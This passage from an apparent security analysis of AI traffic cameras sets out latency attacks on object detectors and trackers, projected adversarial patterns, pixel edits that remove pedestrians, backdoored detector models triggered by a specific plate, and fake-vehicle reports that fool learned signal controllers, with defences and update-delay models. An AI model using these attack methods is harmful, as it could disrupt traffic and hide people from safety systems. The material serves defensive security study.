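The conclusion about delays is less certain. In the survey, the researchers timed NMS on each device with artificial boxes, instead of timing every attack on every device, and compared the results with limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. They judged that NMS would not reach these limits on a GPU, but Chen and colleagues measured a median of 217.8 milliseconds on the Jetson. Differences in settings, such as the confidence threshold and the number of candidates allowed into NMS, may explain the disagreement. A limit of 100 milliseconds is also high for a node that has only 33 milliseconds per frame.

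Newer detectors reduce the problem even when they keep NMS. YOLOv8 produces at most about 8,000 candidates, a third as many as YOLOv5, so NMS has about a ninth as many pairs to compare. In the researchers' tests on ordinary CPUs, attacks on YOLOv5 could cause delays of two seconds, while delays from attacks on YOLOv8 stayed below half a second.

### Moving the attack to the tracker

Some recent detectors, including YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, don't need NMS because they are trained to output one box per object, which leaves few duplicates to remove. They fill a fixed number of slots for every picture (300 in RT-DETR), and the time this takes does not depend on what the picture shows.

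The tracker still has to match the detections in each frame to the objects it is already following. With T tracks and D detections, it compares T × D pairs, then looks for the best assignment. In the worst case, finding that assignment takes time proportional to the cube of the larger of T and D. For example, 7 tracks and 7 detections make 49 pairs, while 40 of each make 1,600. False objects also accumulate because a tracker keeps a lost object for a while in case it reappears.

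In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) exploited this on a Jetson AGX Orin, the type of processor in DataFromSky's larger roadside computer. For each detector, they used driving videos to optimise a pattern that produces as many false detections as possible and spreads them across the picture, so that each gets its own track. They then applied the pattern to 593 frames not used in the optimisation.

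The detector's running time stayed within 1% of normal in every test. The table shows how much the total running time of the detector and tracker rose, and how often it exceeded 33 milliseconds, when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 or 32 brightness steps (8/255 and 32/255).

| Detector | Tracker | Total time at 8/255 | Deadlines missed | Total time at 32/255 | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
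| YOLOv10-n | ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| YOLOv10-n | OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| YOLOv10-n | DeepOCSORT | 2.12× | 0% | 13.15× | 100% |
| YOLO26-n | ByteTrack | 1.18× | 0% | 3.10× | 0% |
| RT-DETR-l | ByteTrack | 1.09× | 0% | 1.90× | 26% |

When the attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range, which people hardly notice, it used up spare processing time but did not make any of these combinations late. The severe results came only at 32/255, about an eighth of the range. A guard watching the video might well notice a change that large, but nobody watches the video at many edge nodes.

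The slowdown also depends on the tracker. BoT-SORT can correct for the camera's own movement, which takes about 12 to 21 milliseconds per frame with or without an attack. A flood of false detections made the tracker 1.23 times slower with this correction on and 3.08 times slower with it off. A camera fixed to a pole moves little, so the system's designer would probably leave the correction out. The node would then be faster overall, but an attack would slow it by a larger factor.

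Crowded scenes also made the attack stronger. At 8/255, the tracker slowed by a factor of 1.06 to 1.69 on a sparse clip, depending on the detector, and by 1.94 to 3.54 on a crowded one. A busy junction may therefore be a better target than an empty road. Many of the false detections were chairs, umbrellas and other objects that a traffic camera doesn't need to track. A node that passes only people and vehicles to the tracker would remove some of these false detections, though an attacker could try to produce false cars instead.

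These tests used a single video stream, but a roadside computer may serve many cameras. Suppose a computer processes one frame from each of 14 cameras in turn, and an attack makes one camera's frames take 13.5 times as long to process. A full round would then take as long as 26.5 normal frames instead of 14, and the frame rate of every camera would fall by almost half. Running each camera's tracker on a separate processor core could confine most of the delay to the attacked camera.

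### Getting the pattern into the picture

*Phantom Sponges*, *Overload* and *TrackFlood* change pixels digitally, after the camera has taken the picture. Gu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this by taking over the camera's driver or image processor. An intruder with that much control could also switch the camera off, but the owner might mistake a latency attack for an overloaded computer.

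Printed patterns have had little success in slowing these systems. Muller, Song and colleagues, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, put the largest delay from an earlier attack of this kind at 0.03 seconds. Their own system, DetStorm, uses a projector instead. It films the scene with its own camera, divides it into zones such as road, building and car, and chooses a prepared pattern for each zone. It then projects the combined picture onto the scene, updating it about 29 times a second.

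The team carried out 34 attacks outdoors, 15 of them in daytime, and recorded them with the camera of a self-driving test car. They then replayed the recordings on several computers. On a Jetson Nano, a small and fairly old edge computer, each frame took an average of 7.17 seconds to process, compared with 0.13 seconds for ordinary driving video. A car at 50 km/h travels about 100 metres in that time. On an RTX 3080, a powerful desktop GPU, the average during the attacks was 0.17 seconds. Comparisons with the ordinary video are approximate because it showed different scenes.

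DetStorm shows that an attacker can cause long delays without touching the camera, at least on weak hardware and when the attacker knows the detector. Muller and colleagues assumed this knowledge in most of their tests. They suggest that such a delay could hide an intruder from a surveillance system, but they tested only driving scenes. Two of the team, Monteuuis and Petit, also worked on the sceptical study of NMS attacks, which did not test DetStorm.

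None of these attack studies used video from a fixed traffic camera. The camera's unchanging view would again make the pattern easier to optimise, but the attacker would have to project coloured light over a large part of the scene for as long as they wanted the delay to last, and passers-by would probably notice.

### Training the detector to ignore false objects

A supplier can use adversarial training to prepare a detector for latency attacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Can't Slow me Down* that false boxes appear more easily in the background than on real objects. Their method, Underload, therefore concentrates the training attacks on the background. Training continues until the expected number of candidate boxes is low enough for the chosen processor to meet its deadline.

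On a Jetson Orin NX, the type of processor in Hanwha's box and DataFromSky's smaller computer, Underload raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 a second. As with other adversarial training, the price is lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. These are the mean average precision scores for YOLOv5s:

| Pictures | No attack, standard training | No attack, Underload | Overload, standard training | Overload, Underload |
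|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, general photographs | 73.3% | 68.9% | 4.5% | 53.3% |
| MS COCO, general photographs | 51.3% | 43.6% | 7.9% | 36.7% |
| BDD, driving scenes | 50.7% | 34.6% | 4.7% | 26.5% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the detector lost only 4.4 points on the first set. On driving scenes, which most closely resemble a traffic camera's view, it lost 16.1 points, or almost a third of its score. A road authority would have to accept that loss every day to prevent an attack that may never happen. Underload might make more sense for a camera guarding a closed yard, where the objects are larger and an intruder has a clear reason to delay the alarm.

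### Limiting the number of boxes

A simpler defence is to cap the number of boxes before NMS runs. If NMS accepts only the 1,000 candidates with the highest confidence, it never has to compare more than 499,500 pairs, whatever the picture contains. Gu, Gao and colleagues point out that a common YOLO program limits its output to 300 detections by default, but applies this limit after NMS. That limit reduces the tracker's work without making NMS any faster.

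Choosing the cap is difficult. Wang and colleagues note that in traffic monitoring, where many objects may be present at once, a low cap could reject real objects, while a high cap would let false ones through. Gu and colleagues measured this trade-off with caps between the detector and ByteTrack. With RT-DETR at 8/255, a cap of 10 detections per frame reduced the slowdown from 1.08 to 1.01 times the normal time, but it kept only 42% of the detections in unaltered video. With YOLO26, a cap of 5 reduced the slowdown from 1.17 to 1.03 times and kept 67%.

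These are poor trade-offs, since the attack at that strength had not caused any missed deadlines with ByteTrack. The cap removes the least confident detections first. Some of those may have been wrong anyway, so the loss may be smaller than it looks, but they can also include distant pedestrians and partly hidden cyclists. A looser cap seems more sensible. With a cap of 40, RT-DETR kept 97% of its detections, and the same cap would cut YOLOv10's output at 32/255 from about 238 detections per frame to 40. Gu and colleagues did not test the caps against attacks that strong.

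An attacker who knows about the cap could give the false objects higher confidence scores than the real ones. The node would then stay on time but discard the real objects, so the attack would hide them instead of slowing the node down.

A cap on detections per frame also doesn't stop false tracks from building up over time. If the tracker accepts 10 detections per frame and keeps lost objects for 30 frames, it can accumulate about 300 tracks. SlowTrack, an earlier attack, uses this build-up. On a Jetson AGX Orin, it raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds.

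*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) places limits inside the tracker. It monitors the number of tracks for unusual growth, restricts new tracks, and deletes those that are young or poorly matched. It also caps the tracks and detections that enter each round of matching. This reduced the tracking time under attack to 6.27 milliseconds and lowered tracking accuracy in normal use by 1.06 points, a much smaller loss than with Underload or the tightest caps. However, the slowest 1% of frames still took at least 48.8 milliseconds in total, which is too long for 30 frames a second. TrackShield also doesn't restore the accuracy lost to the false detections, so the node's results may arrive faster but still be wrong.

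The node can also abandon any frame that takes too long to process. This prevents a queue, but if every frame contains the attacker's pattern, the node may produce no detections until the attack ends. Chen and colleagues add that engineers would have to set the time limit separately for each type of hardware. The node should at least alert its operator after several timeouts in a row, because otherwise the operator could mistake the missing detections for an empty street.

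## Slow security updates and the takeover of cameras

An attacker needs control of the camera to alter frames digitally or edit a detector's settings, and usually gets it through a weak password or a software flaw. The third premise in the case against edge nodes is that slow updates leave these flaws unpatched for longer than in a data centre.

Updates can be slow in three ways. After attackers learn of a software flaw, a camera remains exposed until the supplier publishes a security update (the repair delay) and the camera starts running it (the installation delay). The model delay lasts from the day someone finds a pattern that fools the detector until the supplier replaces the model. This delay is separate because a firmware update can leave the model unchanged.

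### The Flock camera of September 2026

In September 2026, a group calling itself stegan0gram gave journalists a nearly complete copy of the storage of a licence-plate camera it had pulled down from above a roadway. Flock Safety, a US company that supplies many police departments, makes the camera. Cox and a colleague analysed the files with the magazine WIRED and found that software on the camera detects people, vehicles, bicycles and plates. The camera is therefore an edge node, although Flock's servers presumably read the plates.

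Constantin (2026) reports in *Why just destroy them* that an unencrypted part of a Flock camera's storage held a key that unlocked much of the video and still images in another part, although Flock has described its cameras as protected by encryption on the device. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. The camera had photographed 50,200 vehicles in 21 days, or about 2,400 a day.

Lee (2026), in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, found that Flock built the cameras' software on 5 June 2025 on top of Android 8.1, which Google released in 2017 and stopped supporting in 2021. The build included Google's security updates only up to 5 June 2018, so it lacked the later updates Google published for Android 8.1. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, dated from 2017 and was 69 releases behind the last one in its series,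 which came out in 2019.

Flock was still producing new software for the camera in 2025, but the software contained old parts. An owner who installed this build on the day it came out would have had no Android security updates from after 2018.

Lee lists publicly known flaws that affect components in the camera and that suppliers fixed after June 2018. At least two of them could let a program already running on the camera take full control of it, but an attacker would first need another way to get a program onto the camera. Lee did not have the camera or test any of the flaws on it, and writes only that it is "probably vulnerable". Flock may have fixed some of the flaws individually without changing the stated update date. Lee also found login details for Flock's servers in the software but did not try them.

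Flock told 404 Media and WIRED that it takes security seriously and has a public process for reporting flaws. It said it had received no report through that process and did not have enough detail to assess the claims, and it invited the hackers to submit their findings. Flock did not confirm or dispute the age of the software in its statement.

Flock had responded more specifically in 2025, when the security researcher Jon Gaines documented flaws that could give full control of a Flock plate reader. It acknowledged the flaws but said that exploiting them required physical access and that images stayed on the device only briefly after upload. The 2026 case weakens both points. The hackers got physical access by taking the camera down, and the key they found unlocked videos of thousands of vehicle detections, probably at least a day's traffic at 2,400 vehicles a day.

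### Why updates take so long

Camera makers write only part of the software they sell. The chip manufacturer usually supplies the drivers, which let the operating system use the hardware. It writes them for a particular version of Android or Linux. If the chip manufacturer never adapts them to a newer version, the camera maker has to do that work itself, carry over security fixes to the old version one by one, or stay on the old version as it is. This may explain Flock's 2017 kernel, though Flock has not said so.

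Other inherited components also become outdated. Finite State, a company that analyses the software in devices, found that a 2026 home camera from Wansview came with a web-server flaw that had been public since 2002, so the repair was already overdue when customers bought the camera.

Sending updates to roadside cameras can be expensive because many use mobile connections, and some data plans charge by volume. The system file that Lee examined is 1.5 GB, so sending a full copy to 10,000 cameras would use 15 TB of data. Suppliers can usually send much less by including only the parts that have changed, and a new AI model is a small file compared with the full system.

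If an update fails, the camera may not start again, and a technician has to visit it. If one update in 100 failed this way, updating a fleet of 10,000 cameras would mean 100 visits, some of which would need a lift and a lane closure.

Owners also fear that an update will cause an outage. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, mentions recent outages that seem to have come partly from the mass installation of fixes for flaws that AI had found. Testing an update first lowers this risk but takes time. A blog by the vendor IP Security Depot recommends a quarterly cycle, with a week of tests on one camera followed by two weeks on 5% of the cameras. An update published at a random point in the quarter would wait six and a half weeks on average for the next cycle, then three more weeks for the tests, so most cameras would get it after about 66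 days. An owner could install urgent fixes sooner, but with a greater risk of an outage.

Many organisations install updates only when someone decides to. Forescout's *The Riskiest Devices of 2026* reports that devices with special-purpose operating systems, a category that includes embedded firmware, rarely receive updates automatically and often run unsupported versions. Once support ends, the supplier will not fix any flaws found later. In data that Palo Alto Networks published in 2025, 26% of Linux systems were past their end-of-support date.

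### How many cameras an attack would find unprotected

Suppose 10,000 cameras share a flaw and the supplier publishes a security update on day 0. Attackers often study such an update to find out what it repairs, so the update itself can start a race. The simplest model assumes that every camera still waiting has the same chance of receiving the update each day. The share still unprotected after t days is then:

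share unprotected = e^(−t/m)

Here m is the mean installation delay in days. For an attack on day 30 and a mean delay of 180 days, the share of cameras still unpatched is e^(−30/180), or about 0.85, which is about 8,500 cameras. With a mean delay of 14 days, the share is e^(−30/14), or about 0.12, which is about 1,200 cameras.

| Mean installation delay | Unprotected on day 5 | Unprotected on day 30 | Unprotected on day 180 |
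|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 9,700 | 8,500 | 3,700 |
| 14 days | 7,000 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 2 days | 800 | 0 | 0 |

On day 30, the slower fleet has about seven times as many unprotected cameras as the faster one. This understates the difference because the slower fleet's cameras also stay unprotected for longer. After day 30, they accumulate about 1.5 million unprotected camera-days, more than 90 times the faster fleet's 16,400.

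If an attack comes on day 5, a mean update delay of 14 days, which would be respectable for cameras, still leaves 7,000 of the 10,000 vulnerable. Faster attacks therefore reduce the benefit of moderately fast updates and make automatic ones more valuable.

The model underestimates how many cameras stay open to attack for a long time, because every camera in it eventually gets the update. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes a video recorder that was attacking other machines in 2026 and whose firmware nobody had updated since at least August 2014. If 20% of the 10,000 cameras never get the update and the rest have a mean delay of 14 days, about 2,900 are open to attack on day 30, and 2,000 remain so until someone replaces them.

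Data from a real case are closer to the slow fleet. In September 2021, the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision fixed a flaw that allowed attackers to take over its cameras. According to SecurityWeek, attack code was public by October, which roughly matches the 30 days assumed above, and a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) was using the flaw by December. The security company Cyfirma later found that more than 80,000 of 285,000 devices reachable over the internet lacked the fix. Security Affairs dates this sample to July 2022, about ten months after the fix. If 28% of the devices were still unprotected after 300 days, the exponential model gives a mean delay of about 236 days. The real delay was probably longer, since some of the 285,000 devices may never have had the flaw.

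The security company Forescout analysed 25,000 network cameras inside organisations and found that 40% had at least one known flaw, Enterprise Security Tech reported. Axis cameras alone ran 206 firmware versions, nearly half of them close to end of support. Having so many versions in use makes it hard for an owner to test an update on every one. But only 3% of the cameras were directly exposed to the internet. To attack most of the others, someone would need access to the organisation's network or physical access to the camera.

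The situation does not seem to have improved much since 2019, when the video-software company Genetec studied its customers' cameras. SDM's *Almost 4 in 10 Security Cameras Can Be at Risk* (2019) reports that 68.4% ran outdated firmware and that 53.9% of those had known flaws, or 37% of all the cameras. The two samples differ, so the small rise from 37% to 40% means little. Genetec's figures cover over 44,000 cameras whose owners had chosen to share data (Technology Decisions, *Outdated firmware could be putting IP camera security at risk*, 2019), and these owners may look after their cameras better than most.

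### How intruders got into other cameras

The largest recent takeover shows that both slow updates and other weaknesses leave cameras exposed. *Inside Operation CameraSwarm* (Paganini, 2026) describes how one attacker compromised more than 14,000 cameras from the Chinese manufacturer Dahua between 17 June and 22 July 2026, mainly in Ukraine and Russia. The security company Hunt.io reconstructed the operation from files the attacker had left open on a server.

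The attacker used a password-guessing program to reach over 12,300 addresses. Two flaws from 2021 let the attacker create a hidden account on 1,923 cameras whose owners had not installed the fix. The attacker reached another 283 through Dahua's cloud service. These figures add up to about 14,500, the total in ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign* (2026). If they do not overlap, missing updates explain only about 13% of the cases, and password guessing most of the rest.

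An owner who installed the update after the break-in would still have had to find and remove the hidden account, which survives a password change and, on most firmware versions, even a factory reset. The attacker's tools also exploited a weakness in Dahua's account-recovery codes. Only Dahua can fix this weakness, by changing how it generates the codes.

Other cameras were exposed because of how they were set up. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reports that anyone could watch live video from at least 60 Flock Condor cameras and open their control pages without a password. Anyone could also download 30 days of recordings and change settings. The Condor films people instead of license plates, and can automatically turn and zoom to follow them. The reporter confirmed the exposure by standing in front of two cameras in Bakersfield, California,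 and watching the live video on a phone.

Tom's Hardware's *Slovakia discovers Russian backdoors in 279 new traffic cameras* reports that Slovakia's national security authority, the NBU, found backdoors in newly installed speed cameras. The backdoors may have been there when the cameras were sold. Text messages from a built-in list of Russian phone numbers could open remote access, and anyone who knew a camera's internet address could watch its live video without a password. The cameras seem to be a Russian model sold under another name, which the Slovak government at first denied. The authorities have since switched them off. Operators can't rely on a supplier's security updates to remove a backdoor that the supplier built in on purpose.

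| Case | Cameras | How intruders got in, or could have | Would an available update have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock plate camera | 1 | Took it down and copied its storage | No |
| Flock Condor | at least 60 | Control pages open without a password | Probably not |
| Slovak speed cameras | 279 | Reported backdoors and open live video | Probably not |
| CameraSwarm, passwords | over 12,300 | Guessed passwords | Probably not |
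| CameraSwarm, 2021 flaws | 1,923 | Known flaws | Yes |
| CameraSwarm, cloud service | 283 | Weakness in Dahua's service | Probably not |

Only the 1,923 cameras with the 2021 flaws clearly support the third premise. These are a few cases that reached the news, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The Hikvision flaw, for example, left far more devices vulnerable.

### What an intruder can do to the AI

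An intruder with full control of an edge node can change its results by altering the detector's input, the detector itself or its output. They can delete bounding boxes from the output, redraw a forbidden zone or raise the confidence threshold, much as the HiddenLayer team did when it edited the settings of its Wyze camera. They can also replace the model file with one that works normally except when a particular plate or vehicle appears, so an owner who tested it on ordinary traffic would notice nothing.

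The intruder can also alter the video before the detector receives it. Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, removed pedestrians from pictures of a junction in South Carolina. Their program uses a detector to find each person, searches for the most recent earlier frame in which that part of the picture was empty, copies the empty background over the person, and blends the edges. This works well with a fixed traffic camera because the background hardly changes.

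The researchers tested the program on 191 daytime frames at two resolutions, using two detectors:

| Detector | Resolution | Fall in detections | Frames with every person removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 1280 × 720 | 97.59% | 94.48% |
| YOLO26 | 1920 × 1080 | 91.21% | 88.96% |
| Faster R-CNN | both | about 87% | 70.55–74.69% |

The YOLO26 success rates are consistent with 154 and 145 successes in 163 frames. Hasan and colleagues left out frames without a detected person or without an earlier view of the empty background, so the rates cover only frames where the attack was possible. They also seem to have used the same detector to find people and to check whether those people had disappeared. A different detector in the camera might find someone the attacker's detector missed.

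The program processed about 6 to 14 frames a second (0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame) on an A100 data-centre GPU. A hijacked edge node has much less computing power and has to run its own detector as well. The intruder could use a smaller detector or send the video to another computer, but sending it adds delay and traffic that the owner might notice. The test frames were two seconds apart, so it is unclear whether the edits would flicker in continuous video.

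An intruder who only wants the node to overlook a pedestrian does not need to alter the video, since deleting the pedestrian's bounding box after detection takes almost no computing power. Altering the video also deceives a guard watching the screen and an investigator who later checks the recording. Three existing programs for detecting manipulated images did hardly better than guessing on the altered frames, though they had not been trained on this kind of edit.

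There is no evidence that intruders changed the AI's output in any of the camera takeovers described above. The Condor pages allowed changes to settings, but 404 Media describes only people watching. There seems to be no well-documented case of an intruder changing the AI's output on a street camera. Intruders usually have simpler uses for a camera, such as watching its video or using its internet connection, and for the connection, a router is as useful as a camera with a detector. Biometric Update's *Chinese hacking compromised hundreds of thousands of devices containing personal PII* reports on an FBI operation against a botnet that had at one time included over 1.2 million devices, some of them network cameras.

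The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. CameraSwarm came to light because the attacker left a folder open. A stolen video feed produces unusual network traffic, but a slightly raised threshold causes only a few missed detections, which an owner could easily blame on rain or a dirty lens.

### Reusing a pattern on an unchanged model

Slow model updates are a security risk even if nobody breaks into the camera. A detector's parameters stay the same until the supplier replaces the model, so the same image keeps producing the same detections. An attacker who has spent weeks optimising an adversarial patch can keep using it, sell it or publish it, and can improve it after every failed attempt.

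The pattern may still work after the model is replaced, because adversarial examples can transfer to similar models. If the supplier only retrains the old detector with some added pictures, the new version will be similar to the old one and may well have the same weakness.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a supplier replaces the model every d days, and a pattern has a chance r of surviving each replacement. A pattern made just after a replacement then works for an average of:

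expected lifetime = d / (1 − r)

If the supplier replaces the model every 90 days and a printed pattern has a 20% chance of still working after each update, the pattern works for about 113 days on average. With a 70% chance, it works for 300 days. Making the new model different enough can therefore help as much as replacing it sooner. Researchers do not seem to have tested a printed pattern on successive versions of a commercial camera's detector, so the real chance is unknown.

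An attacker who owns the same camera receives the new model when everyone else does, and can also quickly check whether a pattern still works by holding it in front of the camera. The supplier can run the same test with known patterns before release, which would at least prevent an old attack from returning unnoticed.

### AI-assisted attacks on old devices

Old cameras used to have some protection because few people would spend weeks studying the firmware of a discontinued product. AI is weakening that protection. In 2026, the internet company Akamai reported that its researchers had used AI-driven tools to find a previously unknown flaw in the firmware of older Vivotek cameras. The researchers were trying to get ahead of attackers, who can use similar tools.

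Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. In these attacks, AI agents search a target's systems for weaknesses and try to exploit them with little human help. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) covers organisations in general, not cameras specifically. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes it as saying that none of the weaknesses were new, but that the speed, cost and persistence of the attacks had changed. A forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". The agents also create a lot of noise, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future ones may be quieter.

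AI makes delays in installing updates more dangerous. NCSC New Zealand warns that it shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks, leaving organisations less time to update. In the worked example, this means moving from the column for day 30 towards the one for day 5. Suppliers are also finding and repairing more flaws. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had published fixes at record rates over the summer. These fixes help camera owners who install them, but each one may also tell attackers about a flaw that is still open in cameras that have not been updated.

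In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described the growing risk to all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, and the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours. Cameras whose updates must wait for a quarterly test cycle cannot be updated that quickly, so their owners should at least keep them off the public internet.

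### Central systems and good practice

One objection to the third premise is that central systems also fail, and on a larger scale. In March 2021, hackers obtained an administrator login at Verkada, a US company that manages customers' cameras through the cloud, and gained access to about 150,000 cameras, roughly ten times as many as in CameraSwarm. The attack exploited a weakness in Verkada's central account system and did not depend on which firmware the cameras were running.

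But a central system is quicker to repair. Once a supplier has closed a stolen administrator account, that login no longer opens any of the cameras. If the detector runs on a few servers, the supplier can replace it in a day instead of sending it to thousands of devices with different chips. Edge cameras managed through the cloud have some features of both designs. In a Genetec survey reported by Security Sales & Integration's *Genetec Releases 2026 Global State of Physical Security Report*, users named automatic updates, which can sharply cut the installation delay, as a key benefit of cloud systems. However, anyone who takes over the supplier's system may be able to reach every camera. The premise therefore holds for how long a weakness stays open, but not for how many cameras a single failure exposes.

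The other objection is that good practice stops most attacks. Johnson reports that the NCSC wrote in November that "Nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by established security measures. Camera data support this to some extent. teiss reports that attackers tried 67 million times in 2025 to exploit old flaws in Hikvision cameras on British networks, and that firewalls blocked every attempt. An outdated camera behind a well-configured firewall may be safer than an up-to-date one with a weak password on the open internet. Better passwords could have stopped much of CameraSwarm.

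How much good security practice helps depends on whether the owner or the supplier has to follow it. Owners can choose strong passwords, put cameras behind a firewall and install updates, yet 40% of the cameras in Forescout's analysis still had a known flaw. Owners cannot replace the Android version in a Flock camera, change how Dahua generates recovery codes, or get security updates that the supplier no longer makes. A firewall also does not stop someone from taking a camera off its pole or using a printed pattern to fool its AI model.

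## How false detections affect traffic signals and enforcement

At a junction, the edge node reports the vehicles it detects to the signal controller, which uses these reports to decide which road gets a green light and for how long. A missed or falsely detected car can therefore delay many drivers. A licence-plate reader's error usually harms one person, who may be fined or stopped by police in place of someone else.

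### How signals use detections

A phase is a set of traffic movements that have a green light together, and a cycle is one full round of phases. Between conflicting phases, the controller shows yellow, then usually a short red in all directions, so the junction can empty before the next cars enter.

Vehicle-actuated control uses detections to determine whether a phase is needed and how long it lasts, while fixed-time control repeats a stored plan and ignores them. When a vehicle-actuated system detects a car, the controller schedules a green phase that lasts at least a set minimum. Each further car extends the phase until no car arrives for a few seconds or the phase reaches its maximum. *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals* (2026), from CCAT, a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, reports that many US junctions have switched to vehicle-actuated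 control, with cameras or pavement sensors.

Adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS measure traffic and adjust signal timings to suit it, often for several junctions together. Learned control replaces the engineer's rules with a model trained by reinforcement learning. The model tries different timings in a simulator and receives a reward when fewer cars are waiting.

| Type of control | What detections influence | If the camera misses every car on one road |
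|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | Nothing | No effect |
| Vehicle-actuated | Whether a phase comes and how long it lasts | The road gets the minimum green or none |
| Adaptive | The timing of coming cycles, often at several junctions | The road's share of green shrinks |
| Learned | Potentially every decision | Hard to predict |

At a signal with actuated control, a driver whom the camera misses could wait at a red light until another car arrives. An engineer can prevent this by setting the controller to give that road a green light in every cycle, even when the camera detects no car.

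### How missed vehicles create a queue

Suppose a road has a 90-second cycle and 600 cars arrive per hour, or 15 per cycle. During green, one car leaves every two seconds. The queue then changes in each cycle by:

growth per cycle = 15 − (green time in seconds) / 2

If 15 cars arrive at a signal in each 90-second cycle, a 30-second green that lets 15 through keeps the queue the same length. If missed vehicles cut the green to 20 seconds, only 10 cars get through, and the queue grows by 5 cars per cycle, or 200 per hour. At 7 metres per car, 200 cars in one lane stretch back 1.4 kilometres, and a driver who joins the end waits half an hour. Some drivers would take another route before the queue got that long, but it could still block the previous junction.

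The 200-car queue remains after the attack stops because a 30-second green only keeps up with new arrivals. It shrinks only if traffic eases or the road gets more green time. With a 40-second green, the queue shrinks by 5 cars per cycle and takes an hour to clear.

The result depends on how much spare green time the road has. If it normally gets 40 seconds of green, losing 10 still leaves enough time for all 15 cars.

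A fairly small error rate could cause such a loss. Suppose the controller ends the green after three seconds without a detection. Cars pass every two seconds, so one missed car leaves a gap of four seconds and the green ends early. If the node misses each car with probability m, independently of the others, and the maximum green lets 15 cars through, the average number that leave is:

average number of cars = (1 − (1 − m)¹⁵) / m

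At m = 0.06, this gives about 10 cars, so missing 6% of cars would cut the average green to roughly 20 seconds. Real cameras are less likely to cut the green short because they watch a stretch of road over many frames, and the next car may already be in view when the first one leaves. A late detection can have the same effect as a missed one if it arrives after the three seconds run out.

One car with an adversarial pattern could shorten a single green light and delay the drivers behind it. An attacker has to cause the error over many signal cycles to build up a queue, for example by keeping a pattern in the camera's view or taking over the node.

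### How phantom vehicles hold a green

A phantom vehicle on a side road can cause the same queue on the main road. If the side road keeps its green for 10 seconds too long and the cycle stays at 90 seconds, the main road again gets 20 seconds instead of 30.

The side road's maximum green time limits how long a false detection can hold the signal. If the side road normally needs 10 seconds of green and its maximum is 25, the false detection can take at most 15 seconds from the main road in each cycle. The main road's queue would then grow by 7.5 cars per cycle, or 300 per hour, so the limit reduces the harm but doesn't prevent a long queue.

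Holding a green light with a false vehicle may be easier than hiding a real one, because the false vehicle only has to be detected once every three seconds, or once in 45 frames at 15 analysed frames a second. Assuming frames are independent, a pattern that works in only 10% of them would almost always produce at least one detection in that time. If the tracker waits for three detections in a row, the chance drops to about 4% per three-second period, but the signals also react slightly later to real cars.

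### Attacks on signal control in simulation

The best-known early attack used radio messages instead of a camera. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG plans signals using data that connected vehicles broadcast, such as their position and speed. In simulation, false data from one vehicle caused severe congestion. According to Boing Boing's *US smart traffic flow systems vulnerability would allow a single car* (2018), a fifth of the cars took seven minutes to cross a junction that normally took half a minute.

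Later studies have focused on signal controllers trained by machine learning. In *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, Li, Zhu and Feng (2025) studied connected vehicles that also report the other cars their sensors detect. The controller received the number of vehicles on each stretch of road, their speeds, and the current signal phase and its duration. The attack program was also trained by machine learning, and it chose a road and how many fake vehicles to add there. It was rewarded for causing more delay with fewer fakes. One fake connected vehicle, reporting invented detections, increased the average delay by 62.5%. A hijacked edge node could send the same kind of false report, because the controller can't check the node's detections either.

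*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulated a real junction in Cologne. A learned controller chose among eight signal phases every 10 seconds, using the reported queue and the first car's waiting time in each of eight lanes. The attacker could only add cars to the reported queues on one of the four roads.

| | No attack | 10 fake cars per lane | 20 fake cars per lane |
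|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 5.3 s | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Attacker's road, share of green | 46% | 66% | 72% |

With 10 fake cars per lane, the average wait fell only slightly on the attacker's own road, from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, but rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other roads.

Knowing the controller's model hardly helped the attacker. The main attack used an imitation of the controller that the researchers had trained by watching one road and the signals. An attacker with no model, who always reported the longest allowed queue, raised the average wait slightly more, to 17.5 seconds. In a separate comparison, an attacker with the controller's parameters caused a wait of 17.0 seconds, and one using the imitation caused a wait of 16.4 seconds. An attacker who already controls the reported counts may therefore not need model extraction, though it can help an attacker fool a camera's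 detector.

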